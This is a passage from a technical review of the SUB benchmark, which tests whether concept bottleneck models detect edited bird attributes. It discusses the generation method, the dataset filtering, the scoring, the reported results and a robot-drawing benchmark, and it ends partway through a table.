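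This can also happen with subjects that aren't unique. *DCR* (2026) describes the same collapse for a snowy beach or a rainbow at night, which are possible but rare in training data, so generation drifts towards a more common scene.

Training an image generator on more photographs of ordinary Blue Jays would probably not help it much to generate yellow-crowned ones. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple coloured shapes. Models trained on many colour-shape combinations with few images of each did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. The inference to Blue Jays holds only if large generators behave similarly.

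The generator therefore has much the same weakness that SUB is meant to reveal in CBMs. Because species and crown colour were correlated in its training data, it fills in one from the other. Bader and colleagues had to work around this before testing other models.

### Tied Diffusion Guidance

The method, *Tied Diffusion Guidance*, generates a second picture, the guide, alongside the first. The guide shows the attribute on a bird that is easy to generate with that attribute. For the Blue Jay, the procedure is as follows.

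1. Write two prompts: "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown" for the picture to be kept, and "a photo of a bird with a yellow crown" for the guide.
2. Start both pictures from the same random noise.
3. At each step, let the network predict the noise in each picture under that picture's own prompt.
4. Compare the two predictions number by number. Where they are similar, use their average for both pictures. Where they differ, let each picture keep its own.
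5. Average fewer and fewer numbers as generation proceeds, so that the pictures finish independently.
6. Keep the Blue Jay and throw the guide away.

Let rᵢ be the prediction for the Blue Jay at position i and gᵢ the prediction for the guide. The noise that the program actually removes from the Blue Jay is

- (rᵢ + gᵢ) / 2, if |rᵢ − gᵢ| is among the smallest share η of all the differences;
- rᵢ, otherwise.

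The guide follows the same rule with r and g exchanged. The share η depends on the time t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished picture):

- η(t) = 1 when t > t_max;
- η(t) = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))ᵏ when t lies between t_min and t_max;
- η(t) = 0 when t < t_min.

For colours and shapes, Bader and colleagues set k = 10, t_min = 0.2 and t_max = 0.9. The program therefore averages a fraction (0.6/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21 of the numbers at t = 0.8, but only (0.4/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.004 at t = 0.6, when the pictures are barely tied. For patterns, they lowered t_max to 0.6, which keeps the pictures fully tied for much longer.

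| Time t | η for colours and shapes | η for patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.035 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.056 |
| 0.4 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| below 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two images stay identical as long as η is 1, because they start from the same noise and each step removes the same noise estimate, averaged over the two prompts. Both prompts include a yellow crown, but only one names a Blue Jay. Won and colleagues note that diffusion models settle the overall layout in the early steps and the fine detail in the later ones. The yellow patch can therefore be in place before the Blue Jay prompt takes over.

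Once η falls below 1, the tie probably has much less effect than the value of η suggests, because the rule averages the numbers that are already closest to each other, which hardly changes them. Most of the effect should therefore come from the fully tied phase, which is the first tenth of the schedule for colours and the first 40% for patterns.

The prompts also differ by type of attribute. Colours were the easiest, and the word "bird" was enough for the guide. For shapes, the guide needed a named species, and the main prompt also had to preserve the rest of the bird. For example, the prompt for a Blue Jay with a needle-shaped bill asks for "the body of a Blue Jay and a beak like a Hummingbird". Patterns were the hardest. To give a Cardinal a spotted breast, both prompts mention the heavily spotted Brown Thrasher and name the pattern. Otherwise, the guide might lose its spots instead of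 the Cardinal gaining them.

Bader and colleagues chose the settings by looking at results for three to five birds and a few attributes of each type, since tuning them through the whole pipeline would have taken too many resources. Their evidence that the method beats plain prompting is also visual. They show eight side-by-side examples but report no success rates. In one example, a White Pelican with a pink crown, the prompt alone was enough. In some cases the two pictures converged, and the guide image ended up showing the same bird as the other.

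*DCR* estimates what the generator would draw if the prompt left out the rare element, and steers the image away from that result. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) instead moves gradually from a common prompt to the rare one.

### From 742,500 pictures to 38,400

Tied Diffusion Guidance often fails, so Bader and colleagues generated far more pictures than they needed and discarded most of them.

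| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Species that FLUX draws reliably | 33 of 200 |
| Attributes that a question-answering model can recognise | 45 of 312 |
| All pairings of the two | 1,485 |
| Pictures generated, 500 per pairing | 742,500 |
| Pairings after the automatic check | 831 |
| Pairings after the human check | 768, covering 32 attributes |
| Final pictures, 50 per pairing | 38,400 |

To choose the species, they generated 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier identified all 20 correctly. The classifier was 88% accurate on real CUB test photographs.

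The attributes were chosen using InternVL-2.5-8B, a vision-language model (VLM) that answers written questions about images. For each group of attributes, such as eye colour, the model had to pick the right option from a list that included "Other". The 45 attributes kept were those on which it reached at least 90% accuracy across all of CUB at some confidence threshold between 60% and 95%. This test has the same weakness as the usual test of CBMs, because on ordinary photographs a model could answer correctly by recognising the species.

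The 1,485 pairings must include every combination, even those in which the species already has the attribute, because 1,485 is exactly 33 × 45. Bader and colleagues describe them as combinations in which the bird lacks the attribute, but the cases in which it already had the attribute were removed later, by the human check.

InternVL then answered the same kind of question about each generated picture. Bader and colleagues discarded the pictures with wrong answers, including some birds with no visible change and others with the wrong part changed. They ranked the rest by the model's confidence in the target attribute and kept the top 50 of the 500 generated for each pairing. They dropped any pairing with fewer than 50 correct pictures, so a pairing could be kept even if nine out of ten attempts had failed.

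Four volunteers looked at 40 random pictures per attribute and answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether the attribute was there and whether the bird still looked like its species. Bader and colleagues dropped any attribute with less than 90% "yes" answers. They also dropped individual species-attribute pairings where the attribute was often wrong, where too much else had changed, or where the species already had the attribute. The final set averages 24 species per attribute, so 40 pictures come to fewer than two per pairing, which is very little evidence for decisions about individual pairings.

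#### Why there are three different numbers of concepts

The published abstract by Bader and colleagues gives 45 concepts, the number of candidates before the pictures were checked. The conference abstract and the project page give 32, the number in the finished benchmark. Of these, 27 are colours, four are patterns and one is a shape, the needle-shaped bill. The crown colours are grey, white, black and pink, so the benchmark does not include the yellow-crowned Blue Jay used to introduce the problem.

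Standard CBMs can be scored on only 17 of the 32 attributes. They have no output for the other 15, because they learn only the 112 attributes that remain after the majority vote and the ten-species rule. A VLM such as CLIP can be scored on all 32, because it can compare an image with any phrase.

### How accurate are the labels?

Bader and colleagues report that 98.9% of SUB's labels for the 17 shared attributes are correct, compared with 57.5% of CUB's, though the two figures measure different things.

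The SUB figure comes from the volunteers' answers, with "yes" counting as 1, "somewhat" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The volunteers knew which attribute to look for, which makes agreement more likely. Their answers also determined which attributes were dropped, so a fresh sample would probably score a little lower.

The CUB figure is how often the crowdworker who described a photograph agreed that an attribute was present when the species list included it. Disagreement isn't always the worker's mistake, since a species list can be wrong for an individual bird. The figure is much lower than the 82% agreement that Saralajew and colleagues found because it leaves out the many attributes that both the worker and the species list mark as absent.

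In a second study, which gives a better idea of SUB's accuracy, people saw three pictures from each pairing and chose the attribute from all the options in its group, without being told the intended answer. They chose the inserted attribute 94.0% of the time and avoided the removed one 96.8% of the time. A detector that agreed perfectly with people would therefore score somewhat below 100% on SUB, but still far above the CBMs that Bader and colleagues tested, so label errors can't explain most of the gap.

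### Does the bird remain the same species?

The bird classifier checked only ordinary pictures, before any attribute was changed. The automatic check of the final pictures covered the attribute but not the species, so only the volunteers judged whether the species was still recognisable. They recognised 27 of the 33 species more than half the time, including 10 that they recognised more than 90% of the time. White Pelicans and Common Ravens were still easy to recognise with a spotted breast, but Western Grebes and Pacific Loons often no longer looked like their species.

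Bader and colleagues reply that an exact match isn't essential. They use many species to make the birds varied, and a detector should report the new attribute on any bird where it is visible. This is a good answer if the question is only whether a detector finds the attribute.

It is less convincing as a defence of the new combinations. If a grebe with a spotted breast comes out looking like a Brown Thrasher, the guide species, a model that copies the thrasher's list would get the answer right, because thrashers ordinarily have spots. If the picture instead resembles no known species, the model may answer wrongly because the bird is strange, not because it habitually copies. Species drift could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

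### Is only one attribute different?

Several features of SUB's construction cast doubt on Bader and colleagues' claim that changing a single concept isolates it, so that a model can't rely on other cues. Later users have accepted this claim without questioning it. Alshami and colleagues, for example, define each SUB sample as an edited image in which one specific concept has replaced another.

Some attributes can't change alone. Six of the 32 concern the bird's primary colour or the colour of its underparts. A bird can't become mainly blue unless several of its parts turn blue, and red underparts normally include a red breast. The prompts can also be broader than the labels. The example prompt for "spotted breast" specifies a spotted belly, although CUB treats the belly and breast as separate parts.

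The guide may also contribute more than the intended attribute. For patterns, the two images are identical for the first 40% of the schedule, when the layout forms, so some of the thrasher's outline or posture could easily remain in the finished Cardinal. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that prompt-based edits with other diffusion methods often alter the background and unrelated attributes. None of SUB's automatic checks would catch such unintended changes, because InternVL answered questions only about the attribute that was supposed to change.

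Selecting pictures by confidence probably favours those in which the attribute is large, bright and unobstructed. That makes SUB easier than a random sample of successful pictures, so failures on it are harder to excuse. But selection may also favour birds that no longer look like their species, since VLMs tend to rely on prior knowledge when the subject is familiar. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored above 97% on both. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs correctly confirmed that every normal animal had four legs, but were right only 25% of the time when the animal had an extra leg.

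Both studies concern counting, and colour may be easier. But if InternVL has a similar bias, it would be less confident about an unusual crown on an unmistakable Blue Jay than on a bird that only vaguely resembles one. Ranking by confidence would then place the best test cases lower. Comparing how recognisable the species is before and after this step would show whether that happened.

SUB has no matching picture of each bird before the change, though one would settle many of these doubts. The guide shows a different bird, and Bader and colleagues discard it. The "removed" attribute comes from the species' list in CUB, not from an earlier version of the picture. Researchers can therefore use SUB to measure whether a detector reports the new attribute, but not how much its output changes when that attribute replaces the old one on the same bird. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out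 this gap in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and built synCUB, a set of paired edits, to fill it, although their checking scheme still needed a category for unintended changes.

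## Do concept models notice the changed attribute?

A concept detector can fail on a SUB picture in two ways. Given a Blue Jay with a grey crown, it may miss the grey crown, and it may go on reporting a blue one. Bader and colleagues score these failures separately, and Alshami and colleagues write the two scores as

S+ = (1/N) × Σ 1[ĉ₊(x) = 1]

S− = (1/N) × Σ 1[ĉ₋(x) = 0]

N is the number of pictures, ĉ₊(x) is the detector's yes-or-no output for the inserted attribute in picture x, and ĉ₋(x) is its output for the removed one. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. S+ is the share of pictures in which the detector reports the grey crown, and S− is the share in which it correctly reports no blue crown. A grounded detector would score near 100% on both. The other concept outputs and the predicted species don't affect either score.

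For CBMs, the scores cover the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB list, or roughly 20,000 images if these attributes have the average number of species. The published scores are averages over all 17, so a detector that always finds one colour and never another would appear mediocre overall.

### The first scores

Bader and colleagues tested several CBMs and one concept embedding model (CEM). These are the results for models trained on yes-or-no, class-level labels:

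| | S+ | S− | Concepts correct on CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, separate network for each concept | 0.39% | 100% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

The CUB figure for people is how often crowdworkers' answers matched the majority vote for the species. Every figure in the last column is at most 3.4 points lower when only the 17 shared attributes are counted.

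The drop from 96.7% to 40.8% looks dramatic, but the two numbers measure different things. Concept accuracy on CUB mostly rewards a model for reporting absent attributes as absent, while S+ counts only attributes that are present. A rough bound makes the comparison fairer. About a fifth of the entries in CUB's species lists are "present", and the independent CBM gets 4.1% of entries wrong on the 17 shared attributes. Even if every error were a missed attribute, it would still report

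1 − 0.041 / 0.20 ≈ 80%

of the attributes that the lists mark as present. If the shared attributes are about as common as the others, the detection rate falls from at least 80% on photographs to 41% on SUB. That is still a large drop.

Using a separate network for each concept, so that the networks could not share features, helped Heidemann and colleagues with drawn shapes. The CBM that tests this idea predicted that almost every attribute on SUB was absent. Its score of 79.4% on CUB is about what a model would get by always predicting "absent", so its networks probably learned very little. Their scores are therefore poor evidence for or against grounding.

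### What a guess would score

Bader and colleagues compare the scores with a chance level of 50% and conclude that every CBM detects the inserted attribute less often than chance. But 50% is the chance level only for a detector that tosses a coin. Suppose a detector ignores the picture and reports any attribute as present with probability p. Then

S+ = p and S− = 1 − p.

A model that guesses without using the image can reach any S+ by answering "present" more often, but this lowers its S−. If it answered "present" as often as CUB's species lists mark attributes as present, it would score about 20% on S+ and 80% on S−. An S+ of 40.8% is therefore not generally worse than guessing, and an S− of 94% alone does not show that a model does better than guessing.

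The sum of the two scores is harder to inflate because it is 100 for every value of p. Neither group of researchers reports this sum, so the sums here are calculated from their published figures.

| Behaviour | S+ | S− | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "absent" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always answers "present" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Recognises the original species and copies its list | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |
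| Detects the attribute | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The independent CBM's sum is 92.4. It predicted the attribute removed from the bird in 48.4% of cases, more often than the inserted one (40.8%). The sum is 88.3 for the joint CBM, 132.9 for CEM and 190.8 for people.

The sum of S+ and S− also sets a minimum for the share of pictures in which a model got both answers right. If the two scores cover the same pictures, that minimum is S+ + S− − 100%, which is 32.9% for CEM. For the independent CBM, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 40.8%. That model might have detected the crown correctly in two pictures out of five and followed the species list in most of the others, or it might have answered nearly at random. Counting the four possible outcomes per picture (each attribute reported or not) would distinguish these cases, but Bader and colleagues give only the two averages.

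There are two reasons to be cautious about sums close to 100. First, a detector may use a different p for different concepts. Removed attributes are ones that real species have, so they may be more common in CUB than inserted ones. If so, a detector that ignored the picture but favoured common colours would score below 100. Second, the two scores may be computed on different pictures. At least for vision-language models, Bader and colleagues compute S− only where the species' list contains another attribute from the same group, such as another crown colour.

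The score for people comes from an easier multiple-choice test, in which anyone who picked the inserted attribute automatically avoided the removed one. A CBM makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept, so it can predict both crowns or neither.

### Different labels, different habits

Bader and colleagues also varied the training labels, which were either class-level or image-level, and either *hard* (present or absent) or *soft* (graded by the annotator's confidence). Soft labels differ from the soft CBMs described earlier, which pass probabilities to the label predictor.

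| Labels | Training | S+ | S− | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level, hard | Independent | 40.8 | 51.6 | 92.4 |
| Class-level, hard | Joint | 34.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 |
| Class-level, soft | Independent | 12.9 | 94.0 | 106.9 |
| Class-level, soft | Joint | 5.8 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Image-level, hard | Independent | 32.8 | 73.6 | 106.4 |
| Image-level, hard | Joint | 27.1 | 67.1 | 94.2 |
| Image-level, soft | Independent | 11.2 | 91.6 | 102.8 |
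| Image-level, soft | Joint | 6.1 | 92.4 | 98.5 |

For the independent class-level model, soft labels cut detection (S+) from 40.8% to 12.9% but raise S− by even more, so the sum of the two goes up. Soft labels probably train the detector to output middling values for attributes that annotators were unsure about, so fewer outputs pass the cut-off for "present". Bader and colleagues also notice the pattern and suggest that some models may simply have a stronger tendency to predict "absent".

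With hard labels, switching from class-level to image-level labels lowers S+ but raises the sum by 14 points for independent training and 6 for joint training. This fits what Saralajew and colleagues found: their patch-based model focused on the correct body part more often after training on image-level labels. But with soft labels the sum falls slightly, so the benefit isn't consistent.

The joint model has the lower sum in all four pairs, by 4 to 12 points. In joint training, the class error also adjusts the concept outputs, which can push them to carry information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues saw something similar on photographs. When they added joint training to their patch-based model, the species accuracy of a classifier that used only its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The SUB figures don't include the spread across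 training runs, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

### A second test, with newer models

Alshami and colleagues published SUB scores for six models as part of CBM-Bench. All six use the same image network, ResNet-50, and each score is an average over three training runs. Besides an ordinary CBM and a CEM, they tested:

- AR-CBM, which predicts concepts one after another and takes the earlier ones into account;
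- SCBM, which learns how concepts vary together, either separately for each image (SCBM-A) or once for the whole dataset (SCBM-G);
- MCBM, which adds noise and a penalty during training to limit each concept output to information about its own concept.

| Model | S+ | S− | Sum | Concepts correct on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | 33.9 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 1.8 | 84.0 | 96% |
| CBM | 28.3 ± 1.5 | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 89.4 | 95% |
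| CEM | 32.6 ± 1.5 | 52.3 ± 4.7 | 84.9 | 96% |
| SCBM-G | 30.7 ± 1.0 | 51.1 ± 4.6 | 81.9 | 96% |
| SCBM-A | 33.9 ± 1.1 | 52.1 ± 1.7 | 86.0 | 96% |
| MCBM | 32.9 ± 18.2 | 58.9 ± 9.3 | 91.8 | 72% |

Every sum is below 100, so each model predicted the removed attribute more often than the inserted one, by 8 to 18 points. This is better evidence than the original scores because it holds for six designs and, apart from MCBM, the spread between runs is small. MCBM's S+ varies so much between runs that its average is not very informative. MCBM's concept accuracy on CUB is also lower than a model would get by always predicting "absent".

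The ordinary CBM provides a check on the two studies. Its S+ is 6 points lower than the joint CBM's in the original paper, and its S− is 7 points higher, so the sums of the two scores nearly agree (89.4 and 88.3). The two models differ mainly in how readily they predict "present".

AR-CBM and both versions of SCBM explicitly learn which concepts occur together. This should help on ordinary birds and hurt on SUB, where a blue back no longer implies a blue crown. Their sums are lower than the ordinary CBM's, but so is CEM's, and the gaps are too small to conclude much.

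#### What happened to CEM's advantage?

CEM did best by far in the first test, with a sum of 132.9. In the second, its sum was 84.9, below that of an ordinary CBM. According to the methods appendix, the newer setup used 300 passes through the training data, a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, and a single layer of weights to predict the class. None of these settings obviously explains the 48-point drop.

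The newer CEM gets 96% of concepts right on CUB photographs, while the older one got 81.3%. Saralajew and colleagues trained CEMs both ways and got 94.9% with class-level labels and 79.8% with image-level labels. The older CEM therefore looks like a model trained or scored on image-level labels, although Bader and colleagues list it with the class-level ones. It may also have been a less successful training run. Either way, the older CEM's lead is weak evidence that concept embeddings improve grounding. The blurring test described earlier suggests the opposite, since a CEM's concept probabilities hardly changed when the relevant body part disappeared.

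#### A trade-off that training settings control

Alshami and colleagues retrained their models with four weights on the concept errors, from 0.001 to 1. For most models, a larger weight raised S+ and lowered S−, with MCBM as the main exception. Like Bader and colleagues, they interpret this kind of trade-off as a sign that models memorise a concept list for each species.

That reading is doubtful, because a model that memorised the lists and recognised the birds would score near zero on both, with no trade-off. A trade-off appears when detectors differ in how often they output "present". Sums below 100 are better evidence for memorisation, since a tendency to output "present" can't produce them unless it differs between concepts.

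#### Other measures that copying would pass

CBM-Bench also measures *leakage*, the class information that a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries, and *purity*, which is high when each true concept corresponds clearly to a single output. The three hard models (AR-CBM and the two SCBMs) have almost no leakage and higher purity than the soft models, but they do no better on SUB.

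The measures can disagree because a model that recognised every bird and copied its class-level concept labels would output exactly the "true" concepts, so it would have zero leakage and the highest purity the labels allow. On CUB, these scores can reveal extra information in a concept output, but not whether the model inferred the concept itself from the right part of the bird.

### Where the evidence lies in real photographs

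Alshami and colleagues also tested the same designs on photographs, using the *energy pointing game*. An attribution method first marks which pixels raise a concept's output. The score is then

(positive attribution inside the annotated region) / (positive attribution in the whole image).

They used three attribution methods and two further datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, which have outlines of parts such as a car's side mirror or a dog's ear. For CUB they list outlines of whole birds, so the CUB score apparently shows only whether the evidence falls anywhere on the bird. The ranges below cover the six models. The last column averages their listed region sizes, which is roughly the score a model would get if its evidence were spread evenly over the image.

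| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient | Average region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (whole bird) | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | about 12% |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | about 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | about 5% |

Nearly all these models get at least 95% of concepts right, yet most of the evidence for a part lies outside that part. Some of the scores are low because the parts are small. An eye, for example, covers well under 1% of the picture. But even allowing for size, the Pascal-Part results are hardly better than if the evidence were spread evenly over the picture. On CUB, two of the three methods put most of the evidence for a bird's attributes outside the bird.

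The attribution methods all give the same general finding, but their rankings of the models differ too much to show that one design is better grounded than another. On CUB, the ranking by Input × Gradient has a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two rankings. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, so some of the evidence that seems to lie beside a small part may come from the part itself.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, show two clear examples of the problem. A CEM correctly reported a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but the strongest evidence lay on the lamp's stem and on the background. Their remedy, EA-CBM, gives each concept a map of evidence over the image and uses the map's average as the concept output. During training, annotated outlines teach the model three things:

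- the features inside a part's outline should match that concept better than other concepts;
- positive evidence should lie inside the outline and not outside it;
- the output should fall more when the part is blurred than when another region of similar size is blurred.

The third lesson is needed because modern image networks mix information across the picture, so the features stored at the crown's position may also describe the tail. On six datasets with outlines or part locations, including CUB and FunnyBirds, EA-CBM scored 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best of twelve other CBMs on whether the strongest evidence falls on the annotated part. It still beat the others on all six datasets when only 5% of the training images had outlines or part locations.

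Yan and colleagues did not test EA-CBM on SUB, which would be a harder test of the same idea. Grounding requires evidence from the right part of the image, but that isn't sufficient when a colour has been changed. A model can look at the crown, identify the species from a feature such as its crest, and then report that species' usual colour.

### Models trained on pictures with captions

Bader and colleagues also scored six CLIP-style vision-language models (VLMs). These models convert a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how well they match. The match score has no natural cut-off for deciding whether an attribute is present, so the test is multiple choice. For a changed crown, the model compares the picture with every crown colour listed in CUB and with "none", and the best match counts as its answer.

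With A options in a group, a random guess has a 1/(A + 1) chance of picking the inserted attribute and the same chance of picking the original. Averaged over SUB, each chance is 9.3%.

| Model | Picked the inserted attribute (S+) | Picked the original attribute (100 − S−) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 22.5% |
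| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| People | 92.4% | 2.7% |

All six models identify the new attribute far more often than chance, so they get some information from the changed part. But they also pick the original attribute two to three times as often as chance would predict. EVA-CLIP gave a wrong answer in 53.2% of cases, and if both columns cover similar pictures, about two-fifths of those errors were the bird's original attribute. With around ten wrong options, an even spread would put only a tenth of the errors there. On their project page, Bader and colleagues call this a kind of hallucination. But part of the effect may arise because a bird's wing can have more than one colour, and some of the original colour may still be visible.

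EVA-CLIP's 46.8% and the independent CBM's 40.8% are not directly comparable. The VLM only has to rank the new colour above the alternatives, while the CBM's output has to pass a fixed cut-off. The VLM test also covers all 32 attributes, while the CBM test covers only 17. A comparable test would give both models the same options and take the CBM's highest output within each group as its answer. This would also make the result depend much less on the cut-off.

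The VLMs were not very good at recognising ordinary attributes either. On CUB photographs, EVA-CLIP scored 79.4%, while random guessing scored 74.6% under the same rules. This measure takes class-level lists as the correct answers, and people scored only 65.3% on it, so it is a poor test of what anyone can see. Still, these figures do not show that the VLMs could reliably name a crown colour before it changed. Their low S+ may therefore come partly from weak attribute recognition in general, not only from the unusual combinations.

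Newer models that answer questions about pictures may do much better. SUB can't fairly test one of them, InternVL, because Bader and colleagues kept only pictures on which it gave the intended answer.

### Why are the scores so low?

Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the class instead of finding them in the image. This fits their opening example, in which a CBM given an image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown output exactly the standard list of Blue Jay concepts. But this is a single image, and they don't report how often this happens.

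A CBM that always recognised the original species and copied its attribute list would score near zero on S−. The tested models average 50% or more, which rules out this simplest version of the explanation. Copying could still be common if the models often misidentify the species and copy the wrong list, which is plausible because some SUB birds no longer look much like their original species. The wrong list might well lack the removed attribute, which would raise S− even though the model had not detected the attribute's absence in the image.

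A direct test would compare all 112 outputs for each picture with the 200 species lists. The outputs of a model that copies a species list would match one of the lists almost exactly, while those of a model that detects the attributes would usually match none, because SUB's combinations are new. This test needs only the outputs already used to compute S+ and S−.

Evidence from photographs supports some form of copying. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept detectors that could use only small patches of the image, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the detectors could use the whole image, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, 32% with 17 by 17 and 16% with 9 by 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the whole image to 76.2% with the smallest patches, so those patches also left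 out information needed to detect the concepts. But going from the whole image to 33 by 33 patches lowered concept accuracy by only 5 points, while species accuracy fell by 29. Much of the species information in the full-image concept scores evidently came from outside the part that the concept names.

#### The cut-off for "present"

A detector may respond to the grey crown, but too weakly to count as a success under S+. For example, if its output rises from 0.02 to 0.40 when the crown turns grey, this is a failure under S+, even though the output clearly depends on the crown. The large effect of soft labels and the effect of the weight given to concept errors both suggest that such weak responses matter.

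The choice of cut-off can't easily explain why models predict the removed attribute more often than the inserted one, because lowering the cut-off would raise both rates. The published scores don't show how much of the gap between 41% and 94% a better cut-off could close. A ranking test or a curve over all cut-offs would show this.

#### Too few combinations in training

CUB's class-level labels contain only 200 different concept lists, one for each species. Bader and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen too few combinations of concepts to learn each one separately, which would explain why a model learns to copy. The same thing happened in the controlled tests on drawn images described earlier, where a detector for one shape failed once that shape almost always appeared with another.

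Two results on SUB suggest that more varied training data may help. Image-level labels, which vary within a species, raised the sum for hard-label models. VLMs, which have learned from far more varied pictures, favour the inserted attribute over the original one, unlike most of the CBMs. But VLMs differ from CBMs in too many other ways to conclude that variety is the cause. They also still sometimes favour the original attribute, which suggests that training on a large collection of ordinary photographs isn't enough by itself.

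#### The pictures themselves

The CBMs were trained on photographs, but SUB's images come from an image generator. Generated feathers may be smoother or the lighting more uniform, and these differences can affect a network even if people don't notice them. A CBM might therefore do badly on SUB even if its detectors rely on the right visual evidence in photographs.

The human scores only partly address this objection. They show that the attribute is visible, but people can also recognise birds in cartoons, so the scores are weak evidence of what a network trained on photographs can recognise.

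The species classifier that Bader and colleagues used to choose SUB's 33 species is better evidence, because it was trained on CUB photographs. It scored perfectly on ordinary generated pictures of those species, partly because it was used to select them. The score still shows that generated pictures can preserve the cues one such network needs, but not that the CBMs can use those cues equally well for concepts. A species has many distinguishing features, so a classifier can still be right when several are lost, while an eye-colour detector depends on a few pixels.

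Most of the CBMs with hard class-level labels predict the old crown colour more often than the new one, because something in the picture still indicates the species. This is also evidence that the generated pictures are not the only cause of the errors. If the pictures merely made crowns hard to read, the detectors should miss both colours.

Bader and colleagues report CBM results for photographs and for altered generated birds, but not for unaltered generated birds. The instructions in their code repository describe tests only for the inserted and the removed attribute, and the CBM-Bench results don't compare altered and unaltered generated birds either.

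The comparison would need little extra work. The 20 ordinary pictures of each species given to the classifier would provide 660 pictures for the 33 species, and the generator could make more. Researchers would measure how often a CBM detects a Blue Jay's blue crown in photographs, in ordinary generated pictures, and in generated pictures where some other attribute has changed. They would do the same for a species that normally has a grey crown, to check that the CBM can detect that colour in generated pictures. If detection were already lower in ordinary generated pictures than in photographs, much of SUB's low S+ would come from the style of the pictures. If detection stayed near the level for photographs and fell only when grey appeared on a Blue Jay, the new combination would be the likely cause.

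## Can a generated dataset show whether the data or the model is at fault?

When a CBM does badly on SUB, the cause may be its training labels, its concept list, its design or the style of the pictures, and S+ and S− don't show which. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote two generators that make these causes easier to separate. Both derive the class from the drawn attributes with a *labelling rule* that the researchers know but that isn't given to the model. As with the other drawn sets, researchers can change one part of the set-up at a time. Here they can even change the concept list while keeping the images and classes the same.

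The generators represent two uses of a CBM. In decision support, a person corrects the model's predicted concepts to improve its answer. In automation, the model handles routine cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a person.

### Robots with a known rule

The first generator draws cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, which Skirzyński and colleagues borrowed from psychology experiments on how explanations help people learn categories. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two basic versions, such as a round or square head, or knees present or absent. Hands and feet also have subtypes: six kinds of hand (three round, three edgy) and ten kinds of foot (five flat, five pointy). The other seven parts allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are

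128 × 6 × 10 = 7,680 robots.

Each can appear in 71 colour schemes, which makes about 545,000 images. The colours have no bearing on the type, which depends on a score:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round head + round body + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The program then labels the robot a Glorp with probability

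1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)).

A robot with a closed mouth, a round head and a round body but none of the other features has a score of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is a Glorp with a probability of 99.8%. Adding elbows lowers the score to −0.5, which makes it a Drent with a probability of 89%. Only 8% of robots have a score this close to zero, so a model given every feature and the rule would be right 99% of the time.

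Researchers can vary almost everything about the task:

- which parts count towards the score, and by how much;
- which parts are on the concept list, and whether the list names basic versions or subtypes;
- how many concept labels are missing, either at random or three times as often when the concept is present;
- the size and balance of the training set, including how common each subtype is;
- the resolution of the images, which makes small parts such as knees hard to detect;
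- the medium, since the program can also supply a table of features or a written description, and the description can leave a feature out or mention it only vaguely ("it has feet");
- who corrects the concepts, and how often that person or program is wrong.

PyPI's *Concept Benchmark* page documents the software and its image sizes of 8, 32 and 600 pixels. Version 0.2.0, dated 9 March (PyPI, 2026), has a different default rule with only three features, so it doesn't reproduce the main results of the paper's November version without changes. The page also says that a Glorp must have knees, but lists a negative weight for knees.

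### When the concept list is incomplete

People who write a concept list can only name what they have seen. To simulate this limit, Skirzyński and colleagues put six of the ten foot types in the training images and all ten, in equal numbers, in the test images. They compared two concept lists.

The *true list* has seven concepts: mouth, head, body, antennae, ears, knees, and whether the feet are flat or pointy. The *incomplete list* replaces the foot concept with a separate concept for each of the six foot types in the training images, for a total of 12. Neither list includes elbows. The training set has 3,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels, and each result is the average of ten runs.

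| | Before correction | After full correction |
|---|---|---|
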